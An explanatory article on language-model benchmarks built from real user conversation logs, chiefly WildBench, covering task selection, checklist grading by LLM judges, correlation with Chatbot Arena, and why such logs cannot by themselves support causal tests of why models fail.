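# Benchmarks built from real user conversations, such as WildBench, and the limits of using them for causal tests

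## What are benchmarks mined from real conversations, and what would a causal test require?

A benchmark for a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers have usually written the tasks themselves or borrowed them from exams. Since 2023, some have instead mined them from conversation logs, the stored records of what real users and a chatbot wrote to each other. The best known of these mined benchmarks is WildBench, which a team led from the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, with 1,024 tasks chosen from more than a million conversations. Mined benchmarks serve mainly to compare models. People would also like to use them to learn why a model fails, but answering that causal question requires a kind of control that conversation logs don't provide by themselves.

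*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) quotes a user request that begins "hey can you write an essay on the impact of the G20 summit". The user wants the essay to discuss trade, development and the role of young people, run to more than 1,200 words, use beautiful and poetic language with an extensive vocabulary, and include a lot of factual and empirical data and some references to ancient Indian history. The paper sets this request beside "What is the capital of Australia?", a question from AlpacaEval, an older benchmark of 805 mostly simpler tasks.

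Anyone who knows the answer to the question about Australia can mark a reply in a second. The G20 request has no right answer, and a good reply must meet half a dozen demands at once. Some of these conflict, since it is hard to be poetic while including many statistics. A researcher writing test items would probably not have thought of the ancient Indian references. Mined tasks are attractive mainly because they contain combinations of demands that people really make, at the length at which people make them. The average request in WildBench is about 980 characters long, compared with 165 in AlpacaEval. Replies to such requests are difficult to grade, and Lin and colleagues leave the grading to another language model, which uses a list of questions specific to each task.

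A log also contains the conversation before the request. In another WildBench task, a user asked for a spreadsheet formula to find the last matching value in a sheet named Requisition. The user said the chatbot's first formula did not seem to work, then complained that the second was exactly the same and asked for an alternative. The model under test receives the conversation up to and including that complaint and has to write the next reply. A stretch of conversation like this, ending with a user's message, is called a prefix. The earlier replies came from the chatbot the user was talking to at the time, so the model under test has to continue from another model's mistakes.

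### Where the conversations come from

The companies that run popular chatbots hold far more conversation logs than anyone else but seldom publish them. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to competition and the proprietary nature of the data, and adds that few others can afford to run such a service. Researchers who wanted public logs therefore had to offer people something in return for their conversations.

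WildChat, a project of the Allen Institute for AI, offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Visitors used them through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, and explicitly agreed in exchange that the project could publish their conversations with identifying details removed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) reports that the collection contains 1,039,785 conversations held between 9 April 2023 and 1 May 2024. In the paper's sample of 100,000 English conversations, 63% had a single user message. Each conversation comes with the time, the model, a rough location and a scrambled version of the visitor's internet address that researchers can use to guess which conversations came from the same person. The project did not record how skilled the visitors were, what they meant to do with the answer or what mood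 they were in.

The project later released a larger edition, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to the end of July 2025, but the added data differ in kind from the original. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found huge spikes in daily traffic in the later months and traced them to many prompts with identical templates, for tasks such as translation or extracting names from a text. Apparently people had connected their own software to the free service. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onwards. A "real user" in the log can thus be a script, which is a separate problem from how typical the human users were.

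LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected on a website run by LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It contains one million conversations with 25 models, from April to August 2023. The site was free and required no registration, and visitors consented by accepting the terms of use. They could talk to one model, to two models of their choice side by side, or to two anonymous models picked at random. Vicuna, LMSYS's own model, was the default. Almost half of the conversations are with its 13-billion-parameter version, and only about 7,300 are with GPT-4.

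Many visitors came to try the models out. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) even calls the conversations "evaluation sessions, where users probe and compare models". That description fits the side-by-side modes better than the single-model one, but Potts and Sudhof had a similar worry about collections of this type, in which the user acts as an evaluator and sometimes an adversary. They preferred WildChat because they wanted to study more ordinary use.

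ShareGPT was a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes how the group trained the model of that name on about 70,000 of them. ShareGPT's users decided what to post after seeing how a conversation went, and presumably chose the ones they found impressive, funny or useful. WildChat's visitors, by contrast, agreed to publication before they knew how their conversations would go.

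### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's site for comparing models side by side, has also become the usual standard for judging mined benchmarks. A visitor types any prompt and gets replies from two unnamed models. The visitor can keep chatting with both before choosing a winner, declaring a tie or marking both as bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* how the votes become a ranking. They give each model a score and assume that the chance of one model beating another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the first model's score minus the second's. They then choose the scores that best fit the votes. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring model a chance of about 73%. The site, now called Arena, opened in April 2023 and had about 240,000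 votes by January 2024. Arena's *$100M in eight months* puts the total at more than 82 million.

### The vocabulary of causes

Suppose a model writes a poor G20 essay. The cause might be the required length, the conflicting demands for poetry and data, or the way the user added demands one after another. The prompt states the required length, but other possible causes, such as the task's difficulty or the user's skill or mood, can't be read directly from the text. A property that may affect the model's behaviour but that nobody recorded or set is called a latent factor. Researchers can ask people or language models to estimate it afterwards, but those estimates have errors of their own.

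Researchers can study a factor by observation, recording the values that happen to occur and what goes with them, or by intervention, setting the factor themselves and holding the rest fixed. If the factor is the model, WildChat is observational, because visitors chose between separate entrances for GPT-3.5 and, from late 2023, GPT-4. The anonymous mode of Chatbot Arena intervenes, because the platform picks the models instead of the visitor, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) stresses.

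If GPT-4 failed more often than GPT-3.5 in WildChat, the reason might be that people took harder problems to it, not that it was the worse model. Difficulty would then be a confounder, which is something that influences both the factor under study (here, the choice of model) and the outcome (failure). A confounder creates an association between the two that is not an effect of one on the other. Chatbot Arena avoids this confounder because the difficulty of a visitor's prompt does not affect which two models the platform draws. The pairs do not need to have equal odds of being drawn. Chiang and colleagues deliberately show some pairs more often than others, but they know the odds and weight the votes accordingly.

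Confounders are a practical worry for anyone who works with logs. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed almost 8,000 WildChat users over time and found that those who phrased their early requests in more varied ways kept using the service for longer. This may be because keen users both experiment more and stay longer, in which case encouraging newcomers to experiment would not make them stay longer. Zhu and colleagues present the finding as an association and state that current data "cannot assess causal claims".

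Statisticians describe the effects of an intervention using potential outcomes, where Y(a) is the result that would follow if someone set a factor to the value a. For the G20 request, let the factor be the required length and let Y be the grade of the essay. Y(1200) is the grade a model gets when the user asks for 1,200 words, and Y(300) is the grade the same model would get if the request asked for 300 words but was otherwise unchanged. The effect of the longer requirement on this one prompt is Y(1200) − Y(300). WildBench can provide a value only for Y(1200), because the log contains only the 1,200-word version.

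For a whole set of prompts, the quantity of interest is an average. Write A = 1 for a long requirement and A = 0 for a short one, and E for the average over prompts. The average effect is

E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

which compares every prompt with an altered copy of itself. What a researcher can compute from prompts as users wrote them is

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0],

where the bar means "among the prompts that have". This compares one group of prompts with a different group, from different people who wanted different things. The two expressions are equal if the groups are alike in everything else that matters to the grade, and there is no general reason to expect that of requests that users wrote for their own purposes.

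Language models are in one way easier to experiment on than people. A researcher can give a model both versions of a prompt, each in a fresh conversation, as often as needed, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Replies vary from run to run, so it is best to think of Y(a) as an average over many runs. The difficulty is producing the other version of the prompt, because someone has to change only the feature being tested. This is manageable for a required word count but much harder for the user's skill or mood.

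A causal stress test deliberately varies one factor, often to extreme values, to measure its effect on a model's behaviour. For example, a test of length might use the same essay at 100, 1,200 and 10,000 words. The tester must choose the values in advance and either keep the rest of the prompt the same or assign the values at random, so that other differences even out over many prompts. The grading must also be equally strict at every value, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the model.

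### Which model is better, and why does it fail?

Finding which model does better on a set of prompts and finding which property of a prompt makes a model fail require different experiments, although one table of scores can seem to answer both questions. To compare models, a researcher gives them all the same prompts, so that only the model changes. This is a full intervention, with the model as the factor. Latent factors, such as the difficulty of the G20 request or its author's mood, don't confound the comparison, because every model receives the same text. To find the property that makes a model fail, the researcher would have to keep the model fixed and change one property of the prompt at a time.

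Mined benchmarks are built to compare models. Lin and colleagues say WildBench aims to evaluate models on challenging tasks from real users, and they judge it by how closely its scores track Chatbot Arena ratings. In the OpenAI study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) likewise describe the benchmarks others have made from WildChat as attempts to rank models by capability or safety. They associate "controlled conditions" with the older kind of test, in which researchers write the prompts by hand or generate them.

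WildBench's leaderboard breaks scores down by type of task, and Lin and colleagues report that some open models, including Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are weaker on coding and mathematics. A developer can use these results to decide where to look for problems, but they don't show whether the coding itself lowers the score or whether the cause is something else that tends to come with real users' coding requests.

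## How does WildBench turn a million conversations into 1,024 scored tasks?

Most of the million conversations in WildChat would make poor test items. Many requests are trivial, some are near copies of others, and a few make sense only to the person who typed them. Lin and colleagues removed these in stages and then had to find a way to grade replies to the rest.

### Selecting the tasks

Lin and colleagues first filtered conversations by length. The query, the user message that the tested model must answer, had to contain between 10 and 3,000 tokens (the words and word pieces that language models process). They also dropped conversations of more than five turns (a turn is a user message and its reply), because longer ones tend to drift between topics. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of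 WildChat conversations fit within five turns, so this rule excludes few of them.

Keeping only English conversations removes far more data. Suh and colleagues counted 826,319 distinct conversations in the edition of WildChat without toxic content, of which only 474,405 were in English. Lin and colleagues also excluded toxic conversations from WildBench because they wanted to measure what models can do rather than how they moderate content.

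To find near-duplicates, they used a program called SentenceBERT, which turns each query into a list of numbers, or vector, so that queries with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Lin and colleagues discarded queries with a similarity above 0.9, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. They then kept only the last conversation from each device. Someone who used the service every day for a year therefore contributes one task at most, and the benchmark represents visitors more evenly than the raw log does.

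Lin and colleagues then filtered the tasks by difficulty. They had three models, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, analyse the knowledge and reasoning each task required and rate its difficulty on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". They dropped a task only if all three rated it easy or very easy. Filtering by difficulty can distort comparisons between kinds of prompt, but it helps to distinguish between models, since a task that every model handles well cannot rank them.

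From the remaining pool they drew 1,500 tasks at random, keeping the mix of categories close to that of the original data. There are 12 categories, including coding, editing, role playing and advice. The match is only by category: the tasks are harder than ordinary WildChat requests by design. GPT-4-Turbo then summarised what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to weed out nonsensical tasks. That left 1,024, about two thirds of the sample. (The number is a power of two, so the reviewers may have stopped at a convenient total instead of keeping every sensible task.)

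WildBench's tasks are more varied than those in the benchmarks it competed with. Only 6% of AlpacaEval is coding and 3% is mathematics, while over 57% of Arena-Hard, which was also mined from user conversations, is coding and debugging. More than a fifth of WildBench's tasks come from conversations of at least two turns. The average prompt, including earlier messages, is about 3,400 characters long.

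### Keeping the tasks out of training data

A model that has seen a test during training can score well without being any better at the tasks. Because WildChat is widely used for training, Lin and colleagues arranged with the WildChat team to withhold the conversations behind WildBench from the dataset's public release.

Later figures cast doubt on how well the original conversations were withheld. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) started with 135,901 filtered conversations from the public WildChat data. They removed 2,004 that they identified as WildBench's source, set 4,000 aside for testing and trained on the remaining 129,897. Those numbers add up only if all 2,004 were in the public data. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, and anyone who trains on WildChat and tests on WildBench should check for overlap. The 1,024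 tasks are also available for download, so they can enter training data even if the original conversations are withheld.

### The checklists

Each WildBench task has a checklist of questions meant to hold every reply to the same standard. Without one, two people comparing essays on the G20 summit could easily disagree if one rewarded the poetry and the other the statistics. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus each drafted questions. Lin and colleagues combined the two drafts to reduce bias from relying on one model, and people checked that the questions were clear and relevant.

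The checklist for the G20 request includes questions about whether the essay has more than 1,200 words, uses beautiful and poetic language, includes ancient Indian historical references, and contains a significant amount of factual and empirical data. Another question is whether the essay has a clear and logical structure, which the user did not request but would presumably want. A simple program could check the length, but whether the language is poetic is a matter of taste. None of the six questions printed in the paper is about whether the data are correct, so an essay full of invented trade figures could pass all of them.

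The checklist for the spreadsheet task is more about correctness. It covers whether the alternative formula does what the user needs and whether its syntax works in programs such as Excel or Google Sheets. The grader has to judge both by reading the formula, without running it.

Lin and colleagues describe checklists of 5 to 10 questions, but Suh and colleagues counted 11,667 questions in the released checklists, an average of 11.4 per task.

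Lin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the LLM judge. It receives the conversation, the checklist and either one or two replies, and must write an analysis before giving a verdict. They instructed it to use the checklist as a guide without limiting itself to those questions, so it can still mark a reply down for the invented trade figures if it detects them.

### WB-Reward, the comparative score

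WildBench has two scores. For WB-Reward, the judge compares the tested model's reply with a reply from a baseline model. The tested model gets +1 if its reply is much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, −0.5 if slightly worse and −1 if much worse. There are three baselines: GPT-4-Turbo, Anthropic's smaller Claude 3 Haiku and Meta's older Llama-2-70B-chat. If r(i, b) is the result on task i against baseline b, then

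WB-Reward = (1/3) Σ_b [(1/1024) Σ_i r(i, b)].

Suppose a model's G20 essay is much better than Llama's, slightly better than Haiku's and slightly worse than GPT-4-Turbo's. Its average for that task is (1 + 0.5 − 0.5)/3, or about 0.33. The published leaderboard multiplies the results by 100. In June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 59.3 against Llama, 46.3 against Haiku and 1.5 against GPT-4-Turbo, for an average of 35.7.

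These numbers are not win rates, because a reward of 50 could mean that a model was slightly better on every task, or much better on three quarters of them and much worse on the rest.

Lin and colleagues used three baselines because comparisons with a single one can be noisy and biased. Using several baselines can also help separate weak models. Against GPT-4-Turbo, Google's small Gemma-7B and smaller Gemma-2B scored −78.4 and −87.8, so both lost nearly every comparison and the score hardly separates them. Against Llama they scored −36.8 and −60.8, a much wider gap.

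LLM judges tend to favour longer replies, and WB-Reward has an optional correction for this. If the winning reply is judged only slightly better and is more than K characters longer than the loser, the result becomes a tie. With K = 500, a slight win by a reply of 3,600 characters over one of 2,900 counts as 0 instead of +0.5. A longer reply judged much better still gets the full +1, so the rule removes only part of any advantage from length.

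Lin and colleagues argue that WildBench is robust to length bias. Llama-2-70B-chat and the newer Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote replies of almost equal average length (2,965 and 2,983 characters), yet they ranked 33rd and 5th of 40. This shows that length alone doesn't determine rank, but not that length has no effect, because the two models also differ in quality. Another comparison suggests that length might matter. GPT-3.5-Turbo and DBRX, a Databricks model, had almost the same Chatbot Arena rating (1105 and 1106), but GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote much shorter replies (an average of 1,844 characters against 2,576) and got a lower WB-Score (42.1 against 48.9). It may also have scored lower because it was worse at WildBench's harder tasks. Testing whether length affects scores would require changing the length of replies while keeping their quality fixed.

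### WB-Score, the individual score

WB-Score needs no baseline. The judge gives each reply a grade S from 1 to 10, where 3 or 4 means that the reply does not meaningfully help the user, 5 or 6 that it is fair but has problems such as factual errors, and 9 or 10 that it is perfect. Lin and colleagues treat 5 as borderline acceptable and rescale the grade so that this becomes zero:

S′ = (S − 5) × 2.

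A G20 essay graded 8 gets a rescaled score of 6, and one graded 3 gets −4. The WB-Score is the average rescaled score over all tasks.

The maximum score under this formula is 10, but the published table lists GPT-4o at 65.3. The table's scores are evidently the formula's results multiplied by ten, a step the paper's formula leaves out. GPT-4o therefore has an average S′ of 6.53, which corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3 out of 10. The scaling makes small differences look large. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 60.4, which is 4.9 points below GPT-4o in the table but only about a quarter of a point on the judge's original scale.

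WB-Score is also cheaper, at about $5 and ten minutes per model, while WB-Reward costs three to four times as much, according to Lin and colleagues. The two scores can rank models differently. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro came fourth on WB-Reward, ahead of Claude 3 Opus, but its WB-Score was 55.7, compared with 63.1 for Opus.

### How well do the scores match human votes?

Lin and colleagues checked both scores against Chatbot Arena's ratings of 20 May 2024, which were based on votes on difficult English prompts. They measured agreement mainly with the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if plotting the models' scores against their Arena ratings gives a rising straight line and 0 if the two have no linear relationship. They reported the correlation for the 14 models that had results on every benchmark they wanted to compare, and separately for the top six, reasoning that future models will compete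 with the strongest ones.

| Automatic score | Top six models | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| WB-Reward (no length correction) | 0.984 | 0.973 |
| WB-Score | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.909 | 0.925 |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 0.892 | 0.951 |
| AlpacaEval 2, plain win rate | 0.865 | 0.952 |

WB-Reward comes first in both columns. WB-Score beats the older benchmarks only on the top six models. On all 14, it falls slightly behind both versions of AlpacaEval, whose tasks Lin and colleagues criticise as too simple.

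Six models are very few. If they were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.86 to almost 1 for WB-Reward's 0.984, and from about 0.37 to 0.99 for Arena-Hard's 0.909. These intervals overlap so much that the figures are weak evidence for preferring one benchmark to the other. The sample also wasn't random. Lin and colleagues list the six as GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral Large, so four come from just two families. These "top" models also weren't the six highest on the full leaderboard, where Llama-3-8B-Instruct ranked 24th. GPT-4o, which ranked first, is missing.

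The 14 models give a narrower interval for WB-Reward, from about 0.91 to 0.99, but they are also easier to rank. Their Arena ratings range from 1251 for GPT-4-Turbo down to 980 for Gemma-2B. A lead that large means winning about 83% of the time, and most sensible tests would detect it. Close competitors are harder to rank, and two of them can swap places even when the correlation is 0.98. Arena put Claude 3 Opus 19 points ahead of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which means winning about 53% of the time, while WB-Reward put Llama narrowly ahead, by 21.0 to 20.1.

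The judge might also favour its own replies and those of related models. GPT-4-Turbo rated the difficulty of the tasks, helped to write the checklists, judged the replies, served as a baseline and was ranked on the leaderboard. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to prefer their own output, and they used two models for the checklists partly for this reason. Arena's human voters also put GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo on top, so OpenAI's models could have come first without this bias, but it could still have widened their lead.

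Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform instead of general ability. If so, a benchmark that closely matches Arena's results is partly matching the effects of that adaptation.

When Lin and colleagues removed the checklists, the correlation between WB-Score and Arena on all 14 models fell from 0.925 to 0.905. (Their main table gives 0.940 for what seems to be the same quantity with checklists.) Either way, the improvement is only a few hundredths on 14 models, so the stronger argument for checklists is that they make the judge's reasons easier to inspect. For the length correction, they tried values of K from 100 to 1,000, as well as no correction, and found 500 best. It raised WB-Reward's correlation on the 14 models from 0.973 to 0.976 and left the figure for the top six at 0.984.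 Since they chose K with the same Arena ratings that they used for validation, even this small gain may be overstated.

The WildBench paper also reports that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave very similar results as judges. It recommends using just one to save money, though that advice is less sound now than when the paper was published.

### WildBench since 2024

WildBench's June 2024 leaderboard is dated, but it exposed a weakness in AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval, a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 trained further with a method called SimPO had beaten the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench the larger model led, with a WB-Reward of 21 against 14. The smaller model kept up on information-seeking and creative tasks, and information seeking makes up more than half of AlpacaEval. Lin and colleagues therefore attributed the smaller model's AlpacaEval win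 to the benchmark's choice of tasks and its instructions to the judge.

By September 2024 the leaderboard covered 61 models and ranked them by a new score, WB-Elo. To compute it, Lin and colleagues converted the results of both metrics into pairwise comparisons and used these to update the models' existing Arena ratings. This made the ranking faster and more stable. Because WB-Elo starts from Arena ratings, agreement between the two partly results from how the score is computed and can't count as independent validation.

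Lin and colleagues intended to update the tasks regularly. They released a first version in March 2024 and a second that May, and researchers still use the second in 2026. Their stored replies from the leaderboard's models date from August 2024. WildBench became part of HELM, a widely used evaluation package from Stanford University, but HELM went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

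Recent scores are scarce. AnotherWrapper's *Wild Bench* (2026), a page that collects published results, listed eight models in August 2026. The top five were all from the French company Mistral, with Mistral Large 3 and the much smaller Ministral 3 14B tied for first at 68.5%. That is higher than the 65.3 GPT-4o scored in 2024, but the scores are comparable only if the same judge graded both models. A Stanford database of benchmark results lists WildBench as not yet saturated, meaning that models can still improve on it, but this is hard to confirm without scores for the strongest current models.

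Researchers have since replaced the judge, though not always with the same model. *SPARD* (2026), which presents a training method, used GPT-4o. *SARL* (2026), about a method that rewards the structure of a model's reasoning, had three judges grade the same WildBench replies from versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One version, trained with direct preference optimisation (a common method that uses pairs of better and worse replies), scored 0.43 points above the untrained model with GPT-4o as judge, but 7.98 points below it with Claude-5-sonnet. A version trained with SARL beat the untrained model under all three judges, but its lead shrank from 9.10 points with GPT-4o to 1.82 with Claude-5-sonnet. Lin and colleagues had compared judges on a leaderboard of very different models, but versions of one model are closer together, and a change of judge can reverse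 their order.

### Comparing ways to train an assistant

Developers now use WildBench more to check whether a change in training has helped than to rank famous models. Suh and colleagues used it to compare user simulators, which are language models that play the user in a conversation with another model. Simulators let developers train an assistant on whole conversations without hiring people, but it is unclear which kind produces the best assistant.

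Suh and colleagues trained separate copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different user simulator. The assistant and simulator talked for up to five turns, two LLM judges graded the conversation, and training pushed the assistant towards higher grades. The judges and grading rules stayed the same throughout. The simplest simulator was an ordinary model told to role-play a user. A second began with a real user's first message, and a third had a persona, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers. The fourth was a model they had trained on the messages of real WildChat users.

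They then tested the assistants on WildBench, but replaced WB-Reward and WB-Score with a vote by three newer judge models on whether each reply satisfied each checklist question. The untrained assistant satisfied 51.1% of them. Training with the three role-playing simulators raised this to 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, and training with the simulator built from real messages raised it to 61.5%. This measure is easy to interpret, but it makes the checklist the whole standard rather than a guide, so a G20 essay with invented statistics would lose nothing unless a checklist question covered them.

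Suh and colleagues also asked 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with the help of two anonymous assistants, choosing the reply they preferred at every turn. On WildBench, an assistant won a task if it satisfied more checklist items than the other. Ties counted towards the win rate in both tests.

| Comparison | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
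| Simplest role-play training against no training | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Real-message training against no training | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Real-message training against simplest role-play training | 63.9% | 57.3% |

WildBench ranked the three assistants in the same order as people did, which supports its validity independently of Arena. But its margins were larger, and it showed a small benefit from role-play training where people showed no clear preference. People judged different tasks, so the numbers needn't match. Still, a modest win on WildBench may be too small for users to notice.

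The best simulator was trained on the public WildChat data, which may overlap with WildBench, so its training data may have included users' messages from some of the test conversations. Any overlap is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the assistant would have been exposed to those messages only indirectly and the participants' writing tasks came from a separate list.

Suh and colleagues could draw a causal conclusion from WildBench because they varied the training rather than a property of the prompts. When they broke the results down by type of task, the real-message assistant led the simplest role-play assistant by 12.9 percentage points on creative writing but had no significant lead on coding or mathematics. They hypothesize that success on coding and mathematics depends more on problem-solving ability than on interaction with the user.

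A follow-up by Naous and colleagues shows the limits of what WildBench can distinguish. They built simulators that rate each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 before writing the next message, so that training needs no separate judge. Their assistant, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, satisfied 28.8% of the checklist questions before training and between 39.8% and 41.4% afterwards, depending on the simulator and the source of the ratings. Training clearly helped, but the best and worst of the five trained versions are only 1.6 points apart, and sampling each one's replies three times gave standard deviations of up to a point. Repeating the training would add more variation, so the order of the five could easily change. A more reliable gain was that using the new simulator's own ratings cut the computation needed for training by more than half.

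## How do other benchmarks built from user conversations choose their tasks?

Arena-Hard and ExpectBench, which appeared in July 2026, both consist of requests that real people typed to chatbots. More than half of Arena-Hard's tasks concern code, while ExpectBench has no coding tasks, because their makers used different rules to pick tasks from the logs. A score on either benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing its rule.

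### Arena-Hard

LMSYS researchers built Arena-Hard from prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. They used a program to group the prompts by topic, then had a language model check each prompt for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. They discarded prompts and topics that scored poorly and took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics, for 500 prompts in total.

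Taking two prompts per topic gives a rare topic as much weight as a popular one, so the selection was not meant to mirror the site's traffic. The seven qualities probably explain much of the share of prompts about coding. A request to fix a program is usually specific and needs specialist knowledge, while a request for advice about a difficult sister may be just as hard to answer well but would score lower.

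In Arena-Hard, an LLM judge compares each reply with one from a strong baseline model. The 500 prompts are all single messages, so the benchmark cannot test how a model responds to a complaint like the spreadsheet user's. LMSYS reported a correlation of 98.6% with Arena's human rankings, higher than the 0.925 Lin and colleagues found for their 14 models. Models that are good at coding tend to be good at other things too, so a test made mostly of coding can rank them much as Arena's voters do even if its prompts aren't typical of Arena's.

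### Prosa

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, built mostly by researchers at Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that also makes language models. The team started with the 3.2 million non-toxic conversations in the larger edition of WildChat and applied six filters.

| Filter | Conversations left |
|---|---|
| In Portuguese and from Brazil, one per internet address, at most five turns, no redacted text | 3,889 |
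| Between 50 and 8,192 tokens long | 2,537 |
| No near-duplicates (cosine similarity of 0.90 or more) | 2,097 |
| Medium difficulty or harder, according to at least one of two models | 1,420 |
| Fits one of 11 topics | 1,399 |
| Contains a clear request that a judge can evaluate | 1,355 |

Prosa then draws 1,000 of the remaining conversations at random. The first filter removes 99.9% of the conversations, largely because few are in Portuguese. Allowing only one conversation per address also limits the influence of the automated scripts that Hicke and Tomlinson found in the later months of WildChat. Excluding redacted text probably leaves Prosa with fewer requests for help with CVs and formal letters than Brazilians really make, because people often paste personal details into these requests.

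The difficulty rule is the same as WildBench's, with two models instead of three, but the grading is different. Instead of giving one overall grade, Prosa's judge answers yes or no to every criterion on a list, and the score is the percentage of yes answers:

s(m) = 100 × Σ g(m, q, k) / Σ K(q).

Here g(m, q, k) is 1 if model m's reply to task q meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and K(q) is the number of criteria for that task. The first sum runs over all tasks and criteria, and the second over all tasks. A task with 12 criteria therefore counts twice as much as a task with 6.

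GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 criteria, working from each conversation and three sample replies, one of them its own. Malaquias Junior and colleagues then tested 16 models and removed the criteria that all of them passed or all of them failed. They also removed criteria that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and criteria on which a judge's verdict varied between repeated runs. That left 8,408 criteria for 981 tasks.

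The main result is that three judges, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Maritaca's own Sabiá-4, ranked all 16 models in the same order. When the same judges used WildBench's ten-point grading, the two that disagreed most gave only seven models the same rank. With that grading, Gemini 3 Flash put Gemini 3 Pro, from the same model family, first, while the other two put GPT-5.2 first. Yes-or-no grading brought most of the improvement in agreement, since 14 of the 16 ranks matched before Malaquias Junior and colleagues removed any criteria.

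They also report that removing criteria widened the average gap between neighbouring models by 47%, but much of this may be arithmetic. Deleting a criterion that every model passes, or that every model fails, doesn't change the differences in how many criteria the models pass, but it reduces the total those differences are divided by. If all 4,512 deleted criteria had been of these two kinds, the gaps would have grown by 54% without any new information about the models.

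All three judges apply the same list of criteria, so their agreement also can't reveal a bias in that list. GPT-5.2 wrote the list and finished first, with 88.6. It may well be the best of the 16 models, but Malaquias Junior and colleagues have yet to compare their results with human judgements. A cheap judge seems to be enough for this kind of grading. Testing a new model with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge costs about $2.10, compared with the $20 they cite for Arena-Hard.

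### ExpectBench

WildBench and Prosa use a language model to determine what a good reply should contain. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses what the user wrote next.

In one example, a user pastes in a CV and asks for a cover letter for a job teaching digital media at a middle school. Over the next seven messages, the user asks the chatbot to cut the letter to three paragraphs, make it less grandiose, add a witty joke, and mention that the user has just returned to America from China. A language model turned these messages into five criteria, including a personable tone with subtle humour. Some of the messages are complaints, but others refine a draft that the user already likes.

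Li and colleagues chose 12,000 such conversations from WildChat, 6,000 for testing and 6,000 for training. Each had 3 to 15 turns and an original reply of at least 450 tokens, since they reasoned that a substantial reply gives the user something to react to. They removed coding and mathematics because those tasks usually have well-defined standards of correctness. The conversations cover nine languages and average 2.91 criteria each.

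GPT-4o grades each reply from 1 to 5 on how well it meets each criterion. It also had the highest average of the six models tested, at 2.72. The others, open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored between 2.00 and 2.69. To check the grader, Li and colleagues had four people grade 283 criteria, and GPT-4o's grades had a correlation of 0.963 with theirs. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can apply the criteria, but it could still be somewhat lenient towards its own replies and have a high overall correlation. Because it led the next model by only 0.03, even slight leniency could change which model ranks first.

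The low scores don't necessarily mean the replies were bad, because the tested model receives only the first request, while the judge grades its reply against wishes the user expressed later. A perceptive writer might have guessed from the CV that the move from China mattered, but probably not that the user wanted a joke. Other criteria depend on what the original chatbot wrote. The user asked for a less grandiose letter because the first one was grandiose, and a model that wrote a dull letter would have received a different complaint.

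Li and colleagues tested how predictable the criteria were by asking models to guess them from the first request. Even with ten guesses, the best model covered only about 40% of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models fail to infer what users value. But first requests may leave out much of what users want, or users may work out what they want only after seeing a draft. Having people make the same guesses would help separate these explanations. At least some of the criteria are predictable, though, since a small add-on trained on the other 6,000 conversations raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.17 to 2.37.

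Prosa and ExpectBench both draw on the larger edition of WildChat, but they can rank similar models differently. On Prosa, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 64.6 and GPT-4o scored 55.0. On ExpectBench, GPT-4o beat a Qwen3 model twice that size. The benchmarks differ in language, subject matter, criteria and judge, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which of these changed the ranking.

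### Tasks modelled on users instead of taken from them

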